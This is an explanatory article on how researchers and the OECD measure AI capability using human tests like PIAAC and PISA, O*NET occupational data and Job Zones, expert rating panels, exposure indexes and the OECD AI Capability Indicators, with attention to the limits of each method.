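# Measuring AI against human skill tests, occupational databases and training requirements

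## Skill tests, occupational databases and measures of training time

Researchers and governments often assess what artificial intelligence (AI) can do using measures designed for people. These include tests of general skills such as reading and arithmetic, exams for entering an occupation, and databases that record what each occupation requires of its workers and how long they train. Decades of data on human performance seem to make an AI system's results easy to interpret, but it is harder to determine how far interpretations of people's results apply to machines.

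Electricians in the United States train through a three- or four-year apprenticeship or several years of vocational training, and often must also pass a licensing exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Job Zones*, a help page for the US Department of Labor's occupational database. The exam can leave out most of the practical work because human candidates have also spent years pulling cable and finding faults under supervision. An AI system that passes has therefore shown that it can answer the questions, but not that it can do the work.

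Dorsey and Oppler, two specialists in job testing at the Human Resources Research Organization in the United States, describe how test developers connect an exam to a job. The developers first list the job's tasks, then infer the knowledge, skills and abilities a worker needs for them, and write questions to test these. They then collect data to check that scores support conclusions about behaviour at work. Developers normally run that last check on people, so it doesn't show whether an AI's passing score supports conclusions about how the AI would do the job.

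### The Survey of Adult Skills

The best-known test of general adult skills is the Survey of Adult Skills, also known as PIAAC, which is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. It covers literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal when the method is not obvious and the situation may change. Around 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries took part in the latest round, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating*.

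Respondents work on a tablet, and the questions resemble everyday tasks. The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills Reader's Companion* (2024) gives several examples. In one literacy unit, people read a short text about how bread and crackers go stale, then tap the sentence that gives the moisture level at which crackers turn soft. In a later question in the same unit, they put three ways of storing bread in order, which takes some inference. In a numeracy question, they check a list of temperatures against the permitted range for a cold room, −20°C to −15°C. In a harder one, they find and correct a wrong value entered in an online wallpaper calculator.

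The designers kept specialised workplace texts out of the literacy test because these would favour people with background knowledge. Only 9 of the 80 literacy questions have a work setting, compared with 25 of the 80 numeracy questions.

Scores run from 0 to 500. The average across the participating OECD countries was 260 in literacy and 263 in numeracy, as the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports. The OECD cuts the literacy and numeracy scales into six bands, and the problem-solving scale into five. For numeracy they look like this:

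| Level | Score | Share of adults | A question at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | under 176 | 8.6% | Add up the moving boxes needed for five rooms |
| 1 | 176–225 | 16.3% | Find the total length of a three-day bike tour from the daily distances |
| 2 | 226–275 | 30.6% | Open the right month in an expenses app and rank the three largest categories |
| 3 | 276–325 | 30.6% | Decide from a table of arrivals when a zoo most needs extra gate staff |
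| 4 | 326–375 | 12.2% | Work out how long an electric car takes to repay its higher price |
| 5 | 376 and over | 1.7% | Choose the type of graph that properly shows how pilots' flying hours relate to pay |

The literacy scale defines a Level 5, but the test has no questions at that level because the very long documents they require would have taken too much testing time. A person or machine that answers every literacy question correctly has therefore demonstrated Level 4 ability, but the test can't show how far beyond that their ability extends.

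### How one scale holds both people and questions

It may seem odd that a bread question and a person can both have a score of, say, 300. The OECD gets there with item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

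Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is one half. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes b.

With a = 0.021 and b = 268, the formula reproduces, to within one percentage point, the success rates that the OECD publishes for literacy questions at Level 3. For someone who scores 300, a(θ − b) is 0.021 × 32 = 0.672, which gives a 66% chance of success. The chance is 41% for someone who scores 250 and 85% for someone who scores 350.

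The OECD places a question at the score where a person has about a two-thirds chance of answering it correctly. For this question that score is about 302, which puts it in Level 3, although its difficulty of 268 is in the Level 2 range. Saying that someone "can do Level 3 tasks" is therefore a statement about odds. A person at the very bottom of Level 3 answers typical Level 3 questions correctly only a little more than half the time. A person at 300 also gets about a quarter of Level 4 questions right and misses about one in six at Level 2.

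Questions also differ in discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with a person's score, and this can change which questions are easier. In numeracy, a person scoring 150 has a 50% chance of answering Level 1 questions correctly and a 5% chance on Level 2 questions. The chance rises much more steeply for Level 2 questions, so at a score of 300 they are slightly easier, with a 93% chance of a correct answer against 90% for Level 1.

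The method assumes that one number sums up a person's ability and that a and b are the same for everybody. The OECD estimates a and b from human answers. They also hold for an AI only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that a score reflects the same ability in every group that takes the test.

### O*NET and its European counterparts

The survey measures people and has little to do with particular jobs. O*NET, the Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network, holds data on about 900 occupations, arranged in layers, and does not test people.

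The most specific layer consists of tasks. O*NET release 31.0, from August 2026, lists 18,838 of them, each attached to one occupation. For example, cardiologists calculate the areas of heart valves from measurements of blood flow. Analysts link the tasks to 2,087 detailed work activities that different occupations can share, and group these into 332 intermediate activities and 41 general ones. The detailed activity "study details of musical compositions" belongs to the intermediate activity "study details of artistic productions", which belongs to the general activity "getting information". That general activity covers some of the work of both music critics and tax inspectors.

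O*NET describes workers as well as their work, using 52 abilities (such as oral comprehension), 35 skills (such as negotiation) and 33 areas of knowledge (such as law and government). Each is rated for every occupation on importance, from 1 to 5, and level, from 0 to 7. The National Center for O*NET Development's *Data Dictionary* (2026) gives concrete examples of points on the level scale. For written comprehension, 2 means understanding highway signs, 4 an apartment lease, and 6 an instruction book on repairing AI systems. For this ability, school bus drivers are rated 2.75 on importance and 3.00 on level.

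That 3.00 is the average rating from eight trained analysts, who rate abilities and skills for every occupation. It does not come from testing bus drivers' reading. People in the job usually rate tasks, knowledge and work activities, though the Center sometimes uses occupational experts instead. O*NET levels are therefore judgements of what a job requires, made on a scale of examples, and no formula like the one above converts the gap between a person's level and a job's level into a chance of failure.

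*Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of how AI affects occupations and found that 16 of them used O\*NET data.

Europe has separate systems for occupations and qualifications. ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations) is the European Commission's catalogue of occupations and their associated skills, and O*NET links to it. The European Qualifications Framework grades qualifications on eight levels, according to the knowledge, skills, and "responsibility and autonomy" the holder should have. Licensing exams test responsibility and autonomy only lightly, though both matter a good deal when an electrician works alone in someone's house.

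### Human training time and the Job Zones

The time people need to learn a job is a separate, older measure. The Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET, gave each job a grade for specific vocational preparation. O*NET OnLine's *Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP)* reproduces the definition, which is the elapsed time a typical worker needs to learn the techniques, acquire the information and develop the ability for average performance in a particular job. Grades run from 1, for jobs that take only a short demonstration to learn, to 9, for jobs that take over ten years. The time includes apprenticeship, vocational school, on-the-job training, necessary experience in lesser jobs and college aimed at a specific vocation, but not general schooling.

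When O*NET replaced the dictionary, its developers averaged these grades across the old job titles that made up each new occupation and sorted the occupations into five Job Zones. The times below are each zone's grade range converted into months and years.

| Job Zone | Preparation | Approximate time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Up to 3 months | Barista |
| 2 | Some | Over 3 months to 1 year | Bank teller |
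| 3 | Medium | Over 1 to 2 years | Electrician |
| 4 | Considerable | Over 2 to 4 years | Accountant |
| 5 | Extensive | Over 4 years | Surgeon |

O*NET's job zones are coarse. Electricians are in a zone for one to two years of training, although O*NET OnLine lists three or four years of apprenticeship for them. Zone 5 has no upper limit, so it groups occupations that take five years with surgery, which according to O*NET OnLine takes four years of college and then five to seven years of specialised training. Any study that uses the zones to test whether long human training makes work hard for AI loses most of its detail at the top of the scale, where the question is most interesting.

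Experts also disagree about what a single occupation requires, and a single zone number doesn't show this. When O*NET asked 26 experts how much related experience a new animal control worker needs, twelve chose more than one year and up to two, four chose none, and three chose between two and four years.

In February 2026 O*NET merged Job Zones 1 and 2 into "Job Zone 1-2". According to O*NET's *What's New?* page, 325 occupations, over a third of the total, have updated assignments. Rivkin and Gregory (2025), in *O*NET Job Zones in Transition*, explain the merger by the falling number of occupations that need almost no preparation, which they attribute to automation and rising skill requirements. Research based on earlier releases uses five zones, and its zone number for an occupation may not match the current one.

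### Close to one job, or useful for many

Dorsey and Oppler treat the trade-off between fidelity and generalisability as the central design problem in measuring AI against work. Questions on an occupational exam, such as a licensing exam, stay close to the job. One of their examples, for car mechanics, asks for the cause of a flapping sound near the front of an engine, and an AI's answer is evidence of little beyond its ability to repair cars. General skills tests have the opposite weakness. A rating of an AI's oral comprehension is relevant to hundreds of occupations but is weak evidence of how well it would do any one of them.

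The amount of work is also a reason to use O*NET rather than exams. The example exam, a certification for human resources staff, has 160 questions. Exams of that length for roughly 1,000 occupations would require 160,000 separate judgements about whether AI could answer a question, few of which would apply to other jobs. Taking one occupation from each of 16 broad career clusters cuts the number to 2,560. O*NET has 120 abilities, skills and knowledge areas in total.

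Dorsey and Oppler propose collecting judgements at several layers for the same sample of occupations and comparing them. If ratings of general skills and of exam questions lead to the same conclusions about AI, researchers can apply the quicker general ratings to the rest of the economy. If not, someone will have to do the slow job-by-job work. Dorsey and Oppler also caution that experts who agree with one another may all be wrong, and that the real check is to watch AI systems carry out the activities. This caution applies to most of the literature.

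The proposal is sensible, but it assumes, as human testing does, that general ability predicts performance in many jobs. This is true of people partly because they acquire skills in broadly similar ways. If an AI can draft a contract well but fails to follow a simple spoken instruction on a building site, a general "comprehension" rating will be misleading in both settings. The comparison Dorsey and Oppler recommend would show whether this happens.

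### What "hard for AI" can mean

Claims that a kind of work is hard for AI may rest on any of three different measurements.

An occupation's exposure rating is a judgement of how far AI could speed up or do its tasks. Putka and colleagues separate studies that start from what AI systems can do from those that start from use, for example by matching millions of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude to O*NET tasks. In studies based on use, an occupation can get a low rating for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its tasks. For example, an employer may forbid chatbots, or the worker may need both hands for the work.

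A success rate is the share of attempted tasks on which the AI's output meets a stated standard. It is a test result, and it depends on which tasks the testers chose and how strict they were. Writing an electrician's quotation might get a high exposure rating, but the AI might still fail often if the standard is that the customer could be billed from the quotation. Rewiring a kitchen might have no success rate because nobody has tested AI on it.

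The last kind of difficulty is late arrival, where AI reached the standard on a task years later than on other tasks. Computers could not reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs until long after they had beaten the world chess champion. That task was hard by date of arrival, though it is now easy by success rate. So a finding that long human training goes with low exposure, for example, does not show whether long training also goes with failure or late arrival.

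Human training time is easy to confuse with task duration, the time that someone who already has the skill needs for one task. A cardiologist trains for more than a decade but may read a routine electrocardiogram in a few minutes. A clerk can learn to alphabetize paper files in a quarter of an hour and then need weeks to get through a warehouse of them. A study that finds AI struggling with long tasks therefore does not show that it struggles with tasks that take people a long time to learn.

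## Giving AI the tests made for adults

One way to use a human test on AI is to ask which people would get the same score. Stuart Elliott and the OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project, which he leads, have done this with the Survey of Adult Skills since 2016. Computer scientists usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a numerical score, but a benchmark score means little to an education minister. About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took the first version of the survey between 2011 and 2018, so once AI is placed on its scale, the OECD can report what share of adults score higher and how that share varies by country and age group.

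The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) makes the fullest argument for the approach. A test question is concrete, so two experts who rate it have the same task in mind, which is not true of a phrase like "reading comprehension". Other experts can rate the same questions years later. Because the questions range from easy to hard, the ratings also show what level of difficulty AI can handle.

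In the countries surveyed, 70% of workers use literacy skills at work every day. The 2021 experts placed AI at about Level 3 in literacy, and 59% of all workers both use literacy daily and score at or below that level. At most a quarter of the workforce in any of these countries had the literacy and numeracy skills to outperform AI.

Human skills also change slowly, and sometimes they decline. Average adult literacy barely changed across 19 countries and economies between the 1990s and the 2010s. Among 15-year-olds in OECD countries, average reading scores fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or about a year and a half of learning, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026), a report on the Programme for International Student Assessment. An AI whose score never changed would therefore match a growing share of students.

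### How the experts rated 113 questions

Eleven computer scientists, six of whom had been among the 11 experts in a 2016 pilot study, rated the survey's 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions in December 2021. They received the questions a week in advance and had two weeks to complete an online form. For each question, they gave their confidence that AI could carry out the task as 0%, 25%, 50% ("maybe"), 75%, 100% or "don't know". The scale combined an expert's view of AI with their certainty, so 25% meant that AI probably could not do the task.

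No AI system had been built for the survey, so the experts had to imagine one. The instructions gave a hypothetical research team up to a year and $1 million to adapt published techniques into one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

Each expert then saw their own ratings beside the group average, and the group met online for four hours to discuss the questions they disagreed on most. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts rate separately, see what the others thought and rate again, in the hope that they will agree. The experts could revise their ratings after the meeting, but none did.

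The OECD turned the ratings into a score by counting 75% and 100% as yes and 0% and 25% as no. It left out every "maybe" and "don't know", took the majority of the remaining votes on each question, and dropped questions without a majority. The score for each difficulty level is the share of the remaining questions that had a yes majority.

If five experts say yes to a question, three say no and three answer "maybe" or "don't know", the question counts as one AI can answer, although fewer than half the panel said yes. A fifth of all literacy ratings were "maybe" or "don't know", so the OECD tried two other ways of counting. The first gave less weight to the less certain 25% and 75% ratings, and the second also treated "maybe" as half a yes. The literacy score rose only from 80% to 81% with the first method and 83% with the second. The numeracy score rose from 66% to 67% and 73%.

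These scores are expectations and not success rates, because no AI answered any of the questions.

### Results in 2016 and 2021

The table gives the share of questions that most experts thought AI could answer. For literacy, it also gives the share that an average adult gets right.

| Difficulty of questions | Literacy, 2016 | Literacy, 2021 | Average adult, literacy | Numeracy, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
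| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 90% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% | 75% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% | 63% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 50% | 66% |

The experts' expectations in literacy rose by 25 percentage points in five years. A change of panel does not explain the rise, because the score went from 48% to 85% among the six experts who took part both times. The OECD attributes the gain to large language models pre-trained on huge amounts of text, which appeared in 2018.

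An adult in the middle of Level 3 answers 67% of the literacy test correctly, and an adult in the middle of Level 4 answers 86%. AI's expected score of 80% falls between them, and the OECD cautiously compared it with Level 3. About 54% of adults score below that level, 35% score in it and 10% score above it. The headline finding that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy comes from these figures. "Outperform" is a little strong, because the 90% includes everyone in Level 3, and the best readers in that group would probably have matched or beaten the AI that the experts had in mind.

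### Why numeracy came out as a range

For numeracy, the OECD reported that AI could outperform between 57% and 88% of adults. The range reflects the unusual pattern of strengths that experts expected of AI. An adult at Level 2 gets 89% of the easiest questions right and does steadily worse as they get harder. The experts expected AI to get only 67% of the easiest questions right and do about as well on questions of medium difficulty.

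For example, one question in the pilot requires people to count packaged bottles in a picture. Adults find it easy, and counting is easy for a machine, but the experts gave AI their lowest rating because the packaging hides many of the bottles.

AI did not resemble adults at any single level, so the OECD used two. On easy and medium-difficulty questions, AI resembled adults at Level 2, and 57% of adults are at that level or below. On hard questions, it resembled adults at Level 3, and 88% of adults are at that level or below. Using the 2023 survey results in the table of numeracy levels above would change these shares to 56% and 86%.

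The experts' disagreement was much wider than this range. After the first ratings diverged, the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning, which brought the numeracy panel to 15. Five of the 15 gave AI average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave it between 80% and 100%. The majority on a typical question was 62%. If the OECD had required a two-thirds majority, only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions would have remained, compared with 48 of the 57 in literacy. The 40% for the hardest numeracy questions is two questions out of five, and one changed vote could have moved it by 20 points.

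Much of the disagreement was about what "AI" meant. In one question, respondents use a salesperson's logbook of miles driven on each work trip to work out the expenses owed for the last one. The optimists argued that a team could train a system on enough similar tables to solve it. The pessimists agreed, but doubted that a single system could answer this question and also handle the maps, graphs and pictures in the rest of the test. The pessimists were rating one general system, as the instructions required, while many of the optimists were rating a collection of narrow ones.

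The same difference explains why the expected numeracy score fell by 14 points between 2016 and 2021, a drop the OECD itself calls implausible. One expert, Vasile Rus, went from an average of 70% to 2%, and explained that he had assumed a far more general system the second time. Yet the majority view of the six experts who took part in both rounds, including Rus, rose at every difficulty level.

The four specialists received a fuller description of the test, nine sample questions and an instruction to describe the system they had in mind. They still disagreed, this time about the year of preparation. Three thought AI was close enough that a year of engineering would enable it to pass, while one rated AI as it then stood. All four agreed that AI could not yet pass the test but soon would. The numeracy score therefore depended at least as much on the system and deadline each expert imagined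 as on the state of AI.

### The forecast for 2026

The 11 experts also forecast whether AI would be able to answer each question by 2026, and a majority said yes for every literacy and numeracy question. The four specialists made a single forecast for the whole numeracy test and reached the same conclusion. Experts had been much less confident in 2016, when three members of the pilot panel forecast that by 2026 AI would answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy ones.

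The direct way to check the forecast is to give a current model the adult survey, but as of late 2026 nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from PISA, and it is old. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports results for two OpenAI models on a set of PISA mathematics tasks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved 35% of them, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 40%. Students solve 51% on average. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that both models did better than students in reading and science. GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the reading questions and 66% of the science questions, and GPT-4 solved 85% and 84%.

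These runs allow a rough check on the experts' ratings. In 2022 the project had 12 of its regular experts and 33 new ones rate AI on 20 published PISA science questions, and their average confidence that AI could solve them was 61%. GPT-3.5's 66% in science is close to that, although average confidence is not the same measure as a share of correct answers. The weak mathematics results are closer to the ratings of the 2021 pessimists, who had been trying to rate general systems that nobody had adapted to the test. GPT-4 was such a system.

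GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and the strongest models of late 2026 do research-level mathematics and can read charts, photographs and long documents. They should therefore be able to handle both the arithmetic in the adult survey and its mix of formats. The forecast is very probably right in substance, though it would have looked bold in 2016, when the pilot's three forecasters expected AI to fail most of the hardest numeracy questions.

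A forecast score of 100% means that most experts thought AI could answer each question, but a model that usually answers each one correctly can still misread a graph in any one sitting. The experts also rated the questions in the survey's first version, and the latest round has more. For the school subjects, *PISA-Bench* (2025) provides a check. It collects published PISA questions, some with images or figures, to test models that process pictures and text in several languages.

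If current models do answer nearly every question, the adult survey can measure little further progress in AI. Two models with full marks get the same score, even if one is much more capable. The survey is still useful for comparing AI with people, because it shows how many adults read and calculate less well than a widely available machine.

### Occupational exams

Reading and arithmetic are only part of most jobs. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* mentions managing a rowdy class, placing a tile on a roof and negotiating a contract as tasks that a high PISA score does not cover. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes how the OECD project tried practical exam tasks for particular occupations in 2022.

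In July of that year, 12 experts, four of them in robotics, rated 13 tasks from German and US exams in six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. They rated each whole task on the same scale from 0% to 100%, then marked which of its steps AI could do independently. Average confidence ran from 10% to 92%. If seven of the 12 experts count as agreement, the panel thought AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five, and was split on the other four. Most experts thought AI could find the right technical term or write a document with correct grammar. Few thought a robot could place the rods for a perm correctly in someone's hair or smooth the rough edges of a machined metal part.

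The experts found the rating hard. Many knew little about the jobs, and some searched the internet to find out what cosmetologists and nurses do. The task descriptions also left out important details. One task required a three-dimensional computer model of an unspecified object, which could have been a cup or a car. The description of the perm did not include the hair type, which affects how long the product has to stay on.

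Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings. The experts' average confidence was 35% for the manicure, which had a short description, and 19% for the perm, which had a long one. The manicure may be easier for a robot, since it requires less dexterity and raises fewer safety concerns, or its short description may have hidden the difficulties. The pilot could not separate these explanations, because the tasks differed in both respects.

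Long tasks were also hard to rate because errors build up from step to step. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An expert who thinks mainly about the separate steps will tend to overrate the robot on the whole task. The experts also had to guess whether the robot would work in an orderly factory or a home, and whether it was general-purpose or built for the job.

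The follow-up in September 2022 used nine of the 13 tasks, leaving out the written ones and those described in little detail. The project added videos and a revised analysis of each job. The experts now rated AI on a few capabilities that each task involves, such as fine motor skills or language understanding, rather than on the task as a whole. The project chose these capabilities from a list of 18 by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. Each capability had three levels, and the experts rated both the level AI could reach and the level the task required of a person. A task's score was the share of its capabilities on which AI met or exceeded the human requirement, averaged over the experts.

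This score treats every capability as equally important. A nursing robot might understand the patient, plan the lift and move around the ward, but be unable to hold the patient safely. It would meet three of four requirements and score 75%, but no hospital could use it for the lift.

The experts liked the idea of comparing AI with job requirements, but they struggled with the scales. Most scales had some version of "human-like" as their top level, without specifying which humans. The scale for producing language gave web crawl results as an example of basic performance, although that is closer to finding information than to writing. Some experts did not know whether to rate AI's ability in general or only on the specific task, and many answered "don't know" to the question about AI. Experts also held people to a higher standard than machines in work with clients.

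According to Kalamova, the project decided to look for clearer levels and turned to O\*NET for its scales with concrete examples. It also decided to use the occupational tasks differently, to explore how people and AI might divide the work.

### Ratings and direct tests

Apart from the PISA runs, all these results are opinions about how AI would do on a test it did not take. The project's own results support Dorsey and Oppler's warning that such opinions need checking against what AI systems do. Rus changed his numeracy rating by 68 points because he had a different kind of system in mind, and the majority score for AI in numeracy fell over five years even though AI did not get worse.

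The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) still calls expert judgement indispensable. Benchmarks cover the tasks that AI researchers work on. They tend to leave out tasks that have no obvious commercial use or are far beyond current systems, and for these, experts may be the only source of evidence. Experts also have to choose among existing benchmarks and interpret the results. In 2016 and 2021, expert judgement was also needed because no single system could take the whole adult survey. The question was what a team could build in a year, which could only be predicted.

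The project also invited more than 180 additional experts to rate the PISA science questions, to check whether its small panels were unusual. The 33 who did so came to much the same result as the 12 regular panel members. This shows that the ratings did not depend on who was on the panel, though they could still have been inaccurate. The OECD accepted that panels took a lot of time and often failed to agree, and it began to look at direct measures of AI as well.

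There is now little reason to use expert ratings for tests that people take on a screen, because one general model can attempt every literacy and numeracy question without a year of adaptation. Giving a model the test also settles the argument that split the numeracy panel, because everyone knows which system took the test and what help it had. Running the adult survey on several current models would take much less work than the weeks that the experts spent on their ratings, and it would properly test the OECD's 2026 forecast.

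A perm is harder to test, because the test needs a robot, a salon and a person willing to sit in the chair. Few laboratories can arrange this for one occupation, let alone hundreds, so careful predictions may be the best evidence available on physical and personal work for some years. Experts are also still needed to mark work that has no single right answer, such as a product design or a conversation with a patient. They are more reliable at marking than at predicting, because they can inspect the work.

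The project has since chosen to combine expert judgement with direct test results, and it used both in the OECD's AI Capability Indicators.

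## Placing AI on scales of human ability and comparing it with job requirements

The adult survey and occupational exams are too narrow to give a government much help in working out how AI might affect roofers, teachers and lawyers. An alternative is to rate both AI and every job on the same short list of general human abilities, such as language, vision and handling objects. The OECD has used this approach since 2025, following two earlier research groups that linked AI to jobs through human abilities.

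The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives the main arguments for rating AI on abilities instead of tasks. A modern economy has tens of thousands of work tasks but only a small number of basic abilities. Most tasks also need several abilities, and AI may be good at some and poor at others. A receptionist calming an angry visitor, for example, has to choose the right words and read the visitor's mood. If experts only rate the task as beyond AI, the rating doesn't show which ability AI lacks or what kind of advance would change it.

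A scale based on human abilities should last longer than a benchmark, because human abilities change slowly while new models can outgrow a benchmark within months. It should also be easier to interpret. The OECD gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. That score does not show whether the model is ready for use across the economy.

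If the method works, a single new rating of AI's vision updates the estimates for about 900 occupations, including many for which nobody has built an AI system or written a test. But as Dorsey and Oppler point out, a rating of a general ability is weak evidence about any one job. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how researchers link AI to the abilities, and the abilities to the jobs.

### Felten, Raj and Seamans's exposure index

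Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built one of the best-known indexes of this kind. They linked 10 AI applications, such as speech recognition and image generation, to O\*NET's 52 abilities, and then linked the abilities to 800 occupations (Seamans 2024, webinar slides).

For the first link, they asked online crowd workers whether each application was related to each ability, or could be used for it. The share who said yes gives a number between 0 and 1. Adding these numbers over the 10 applications gives the exposure of an ability, A. An occupation's exposure is the average of A over all its abilities, weighted by the importance (I) and level (L) that O\*NET gives each one:

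Exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

Suppose a job uses only written comprehension, which has an exposure of 6, and manual dexterity, which has an exposure of 1. If written comprehension has importance 4 and level 4, its weight is 4 × 4 = 16. If manual dexterity has importance 2 and level 2, its weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The job's exposure is (16 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 20 = 5. Swapping the two weights, as for a job done mostly by hand, gives an exposure of 2.

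Now suppose the first job needs reading at level 6. The weight of written comprehension rises to 24, and the job's exposure rises from 5 to about 5.3. Exposure rises even though the job is harder, because the formula uses the level only as a weight and does not account for whether AI can read at level 6. This is why judges, whose work relies heavily on reading, listening and reasoning, are among the most exposed occupations in the 2021 version of the index.

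The index therefore measures how relevant AI is to a job, and a job can score high even if AI does it badly. The index may still help predict where employers will try AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an OECD article, extended an earlier version of the measure to 23 countries and found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth. However, in occupations that use computers a lot, higher exposure went with higher growth.

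The same occupation can also involve different work in different countries, so *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) uses workers' own survey answers. It finds the questions in the Survey of Adult Skills that best reproduce the US links between AI and occupations, then applies them to survey data from other countries. With two similar surveys added, the data cover 53 countries at all levels of development.

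### Linking work tasks to AI benchmarks

Crowd workers may know little about what AI can do. Songül Tolan, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used benchmarks instead in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021). They linked 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks.

The 59 tasks come from worker surveys and occupational databases, which also show how much each occupation involves them. The 14 abilities come from cognitive science and include planning, navigation, communication and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. Annotators with relevant expertise judged which abilities each task needs, and the researchers separately linked each benchmark to the abilities it tests. The researchers then estimated research activity on each benchmark from the number of documents about it.

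The calculation gives an ability, such as visual processing, a high score if researchers publish a lot on benchmarks that test it. That raises the scores of tasks that need the ability, which in turn raises the scores of occupations that involve those tasks. An occupation can therefore count as exposed to AI even if nobody has built an AI application for it.

Like the crowd workers' answers, research activity is a poor guide to performance. Researchers may write hundreds of papers about a problem because nobody can solve it, and lose interest in a benchmark soon after a system gets a perfect score. Judged by research activity, a solved problem can therefore look less important than an unsolved one.

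### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

The OECD's five-year AI and the Future of Skills project set out to rate what AI systems can do. It published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 as a beta version. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, the main report, lists nine abilities, each with a five-level scale. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the longer technical report, and another 25 reviewed them.

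Level 1 on each scale covers what AI has long been able to do, such as finding documents with a search engine. An AI at Level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Levels 2 to 4 mark the main steps in between, in order of difficulty for AI, so Level 3 does not represent the ability of an average person. For example, most people can pick up an unfamiliar object from a crowded kitchen counter, but this would be an advanced achievement for a robot. The levels of the adult survey are very different because the OECD derives them from the answers of thousands of people.

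The experts rate AI at the highest level at which it performs reliably. They use formal tests if these exist, and otherwise competitions and studies of individual systems. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity have no formal assessments, so ratings of those two abilities depend much more on expert judgement.

The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. The table is based on the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

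| Ability | Level | Leading systems | Main weaknesses at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models, social robots | Limited social perception in language models, simple problem solving in robots |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, for example for planning deliveries | Superhuman only in narrow areas |
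| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing system | Language models rarely went far beyond existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Difficulty judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | No learning from experience in the world |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
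| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories | Trouble with clutter and moving surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | No reliable multi-step work or collaboration with people |

Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, for example noticing that one does not know an answer. Symbolic systems follow explicit rules written in a formal language, unlike language models, which learn from examples.

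No single system has all the levels in the table. The creativity rating is based on AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in games such as chess but can't write a letter. Language models were at Level 3 in language but, according to the OECD, only at Level 1 in problem solving. The indicators rate a collection of systems, whereas experts in the 2021 numeracy exercise were asked to rate one. An employer would have to combine several systems to get all nine levels.

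Every rating is 2 or 3, which the OECD calls "an indirect consequence of our approach to constructing the inaugural scales". The experts put the steps that AI had already taken on the lower levels and the remaining steps on the upper ones, so AI at the time was bound to be rated near the middle. The ratings therefore cannot show that AI is equally far from human ability in, for example, language and vision.

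### Whether the 2024 ratings still fit

The OECD planned to update its indicators for the first time in early 2026. The page *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* on Futurium, the European Commission's platform for discussing digital policy, listed the update as one of the project's two priorities for the year. In June 2026, however, the publications list on the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page included no new ratings.

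The problem-solving rating is the most out of date. In November 2024, the experts thought language models met some Level 3 requirements but were too unreliable to be placed there. They thought the same of the preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The strongest models of late 2026 do research-level mathematics and complete long software projects, so the Level 2 rating is now too low. Weak reasoning was also one of the main reasons language models only just reached Level 3 in language.

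It is less clear how far the ratings should rise, because a system must perform reliably at a level to be placed there. A model that proves a difficult theorem and then misreads a simple timetable might not qualify for Level 4. Models that still invent facts would also fall short of Level 5 on the knowledge scale, the first level at which that problem disappears. The physical ratings are probably less out of date, since progress in mathematics does not by itself help a robot work in a cluttered kitchen.

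The levels may also need to change. If AI reaches Level 4 on several scales, the experts will have only one level left to describe the remaining differences between AI and people. They could add levels near the top, but an AI's old and new ratings would no longer be comparable.

### From ability levels to a gap

A scale of abilities is useful for studying work once jobs are rated on it too. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* set out a procedure for this in 2025. Job experts first judge the ability levels that a sample of occupations and tasks requires. AI tools and statistical methods then extend these judgements to all the occupations and tasks in O\*NET and ESCO. Finally, researchers compare each required level with AI's current level.

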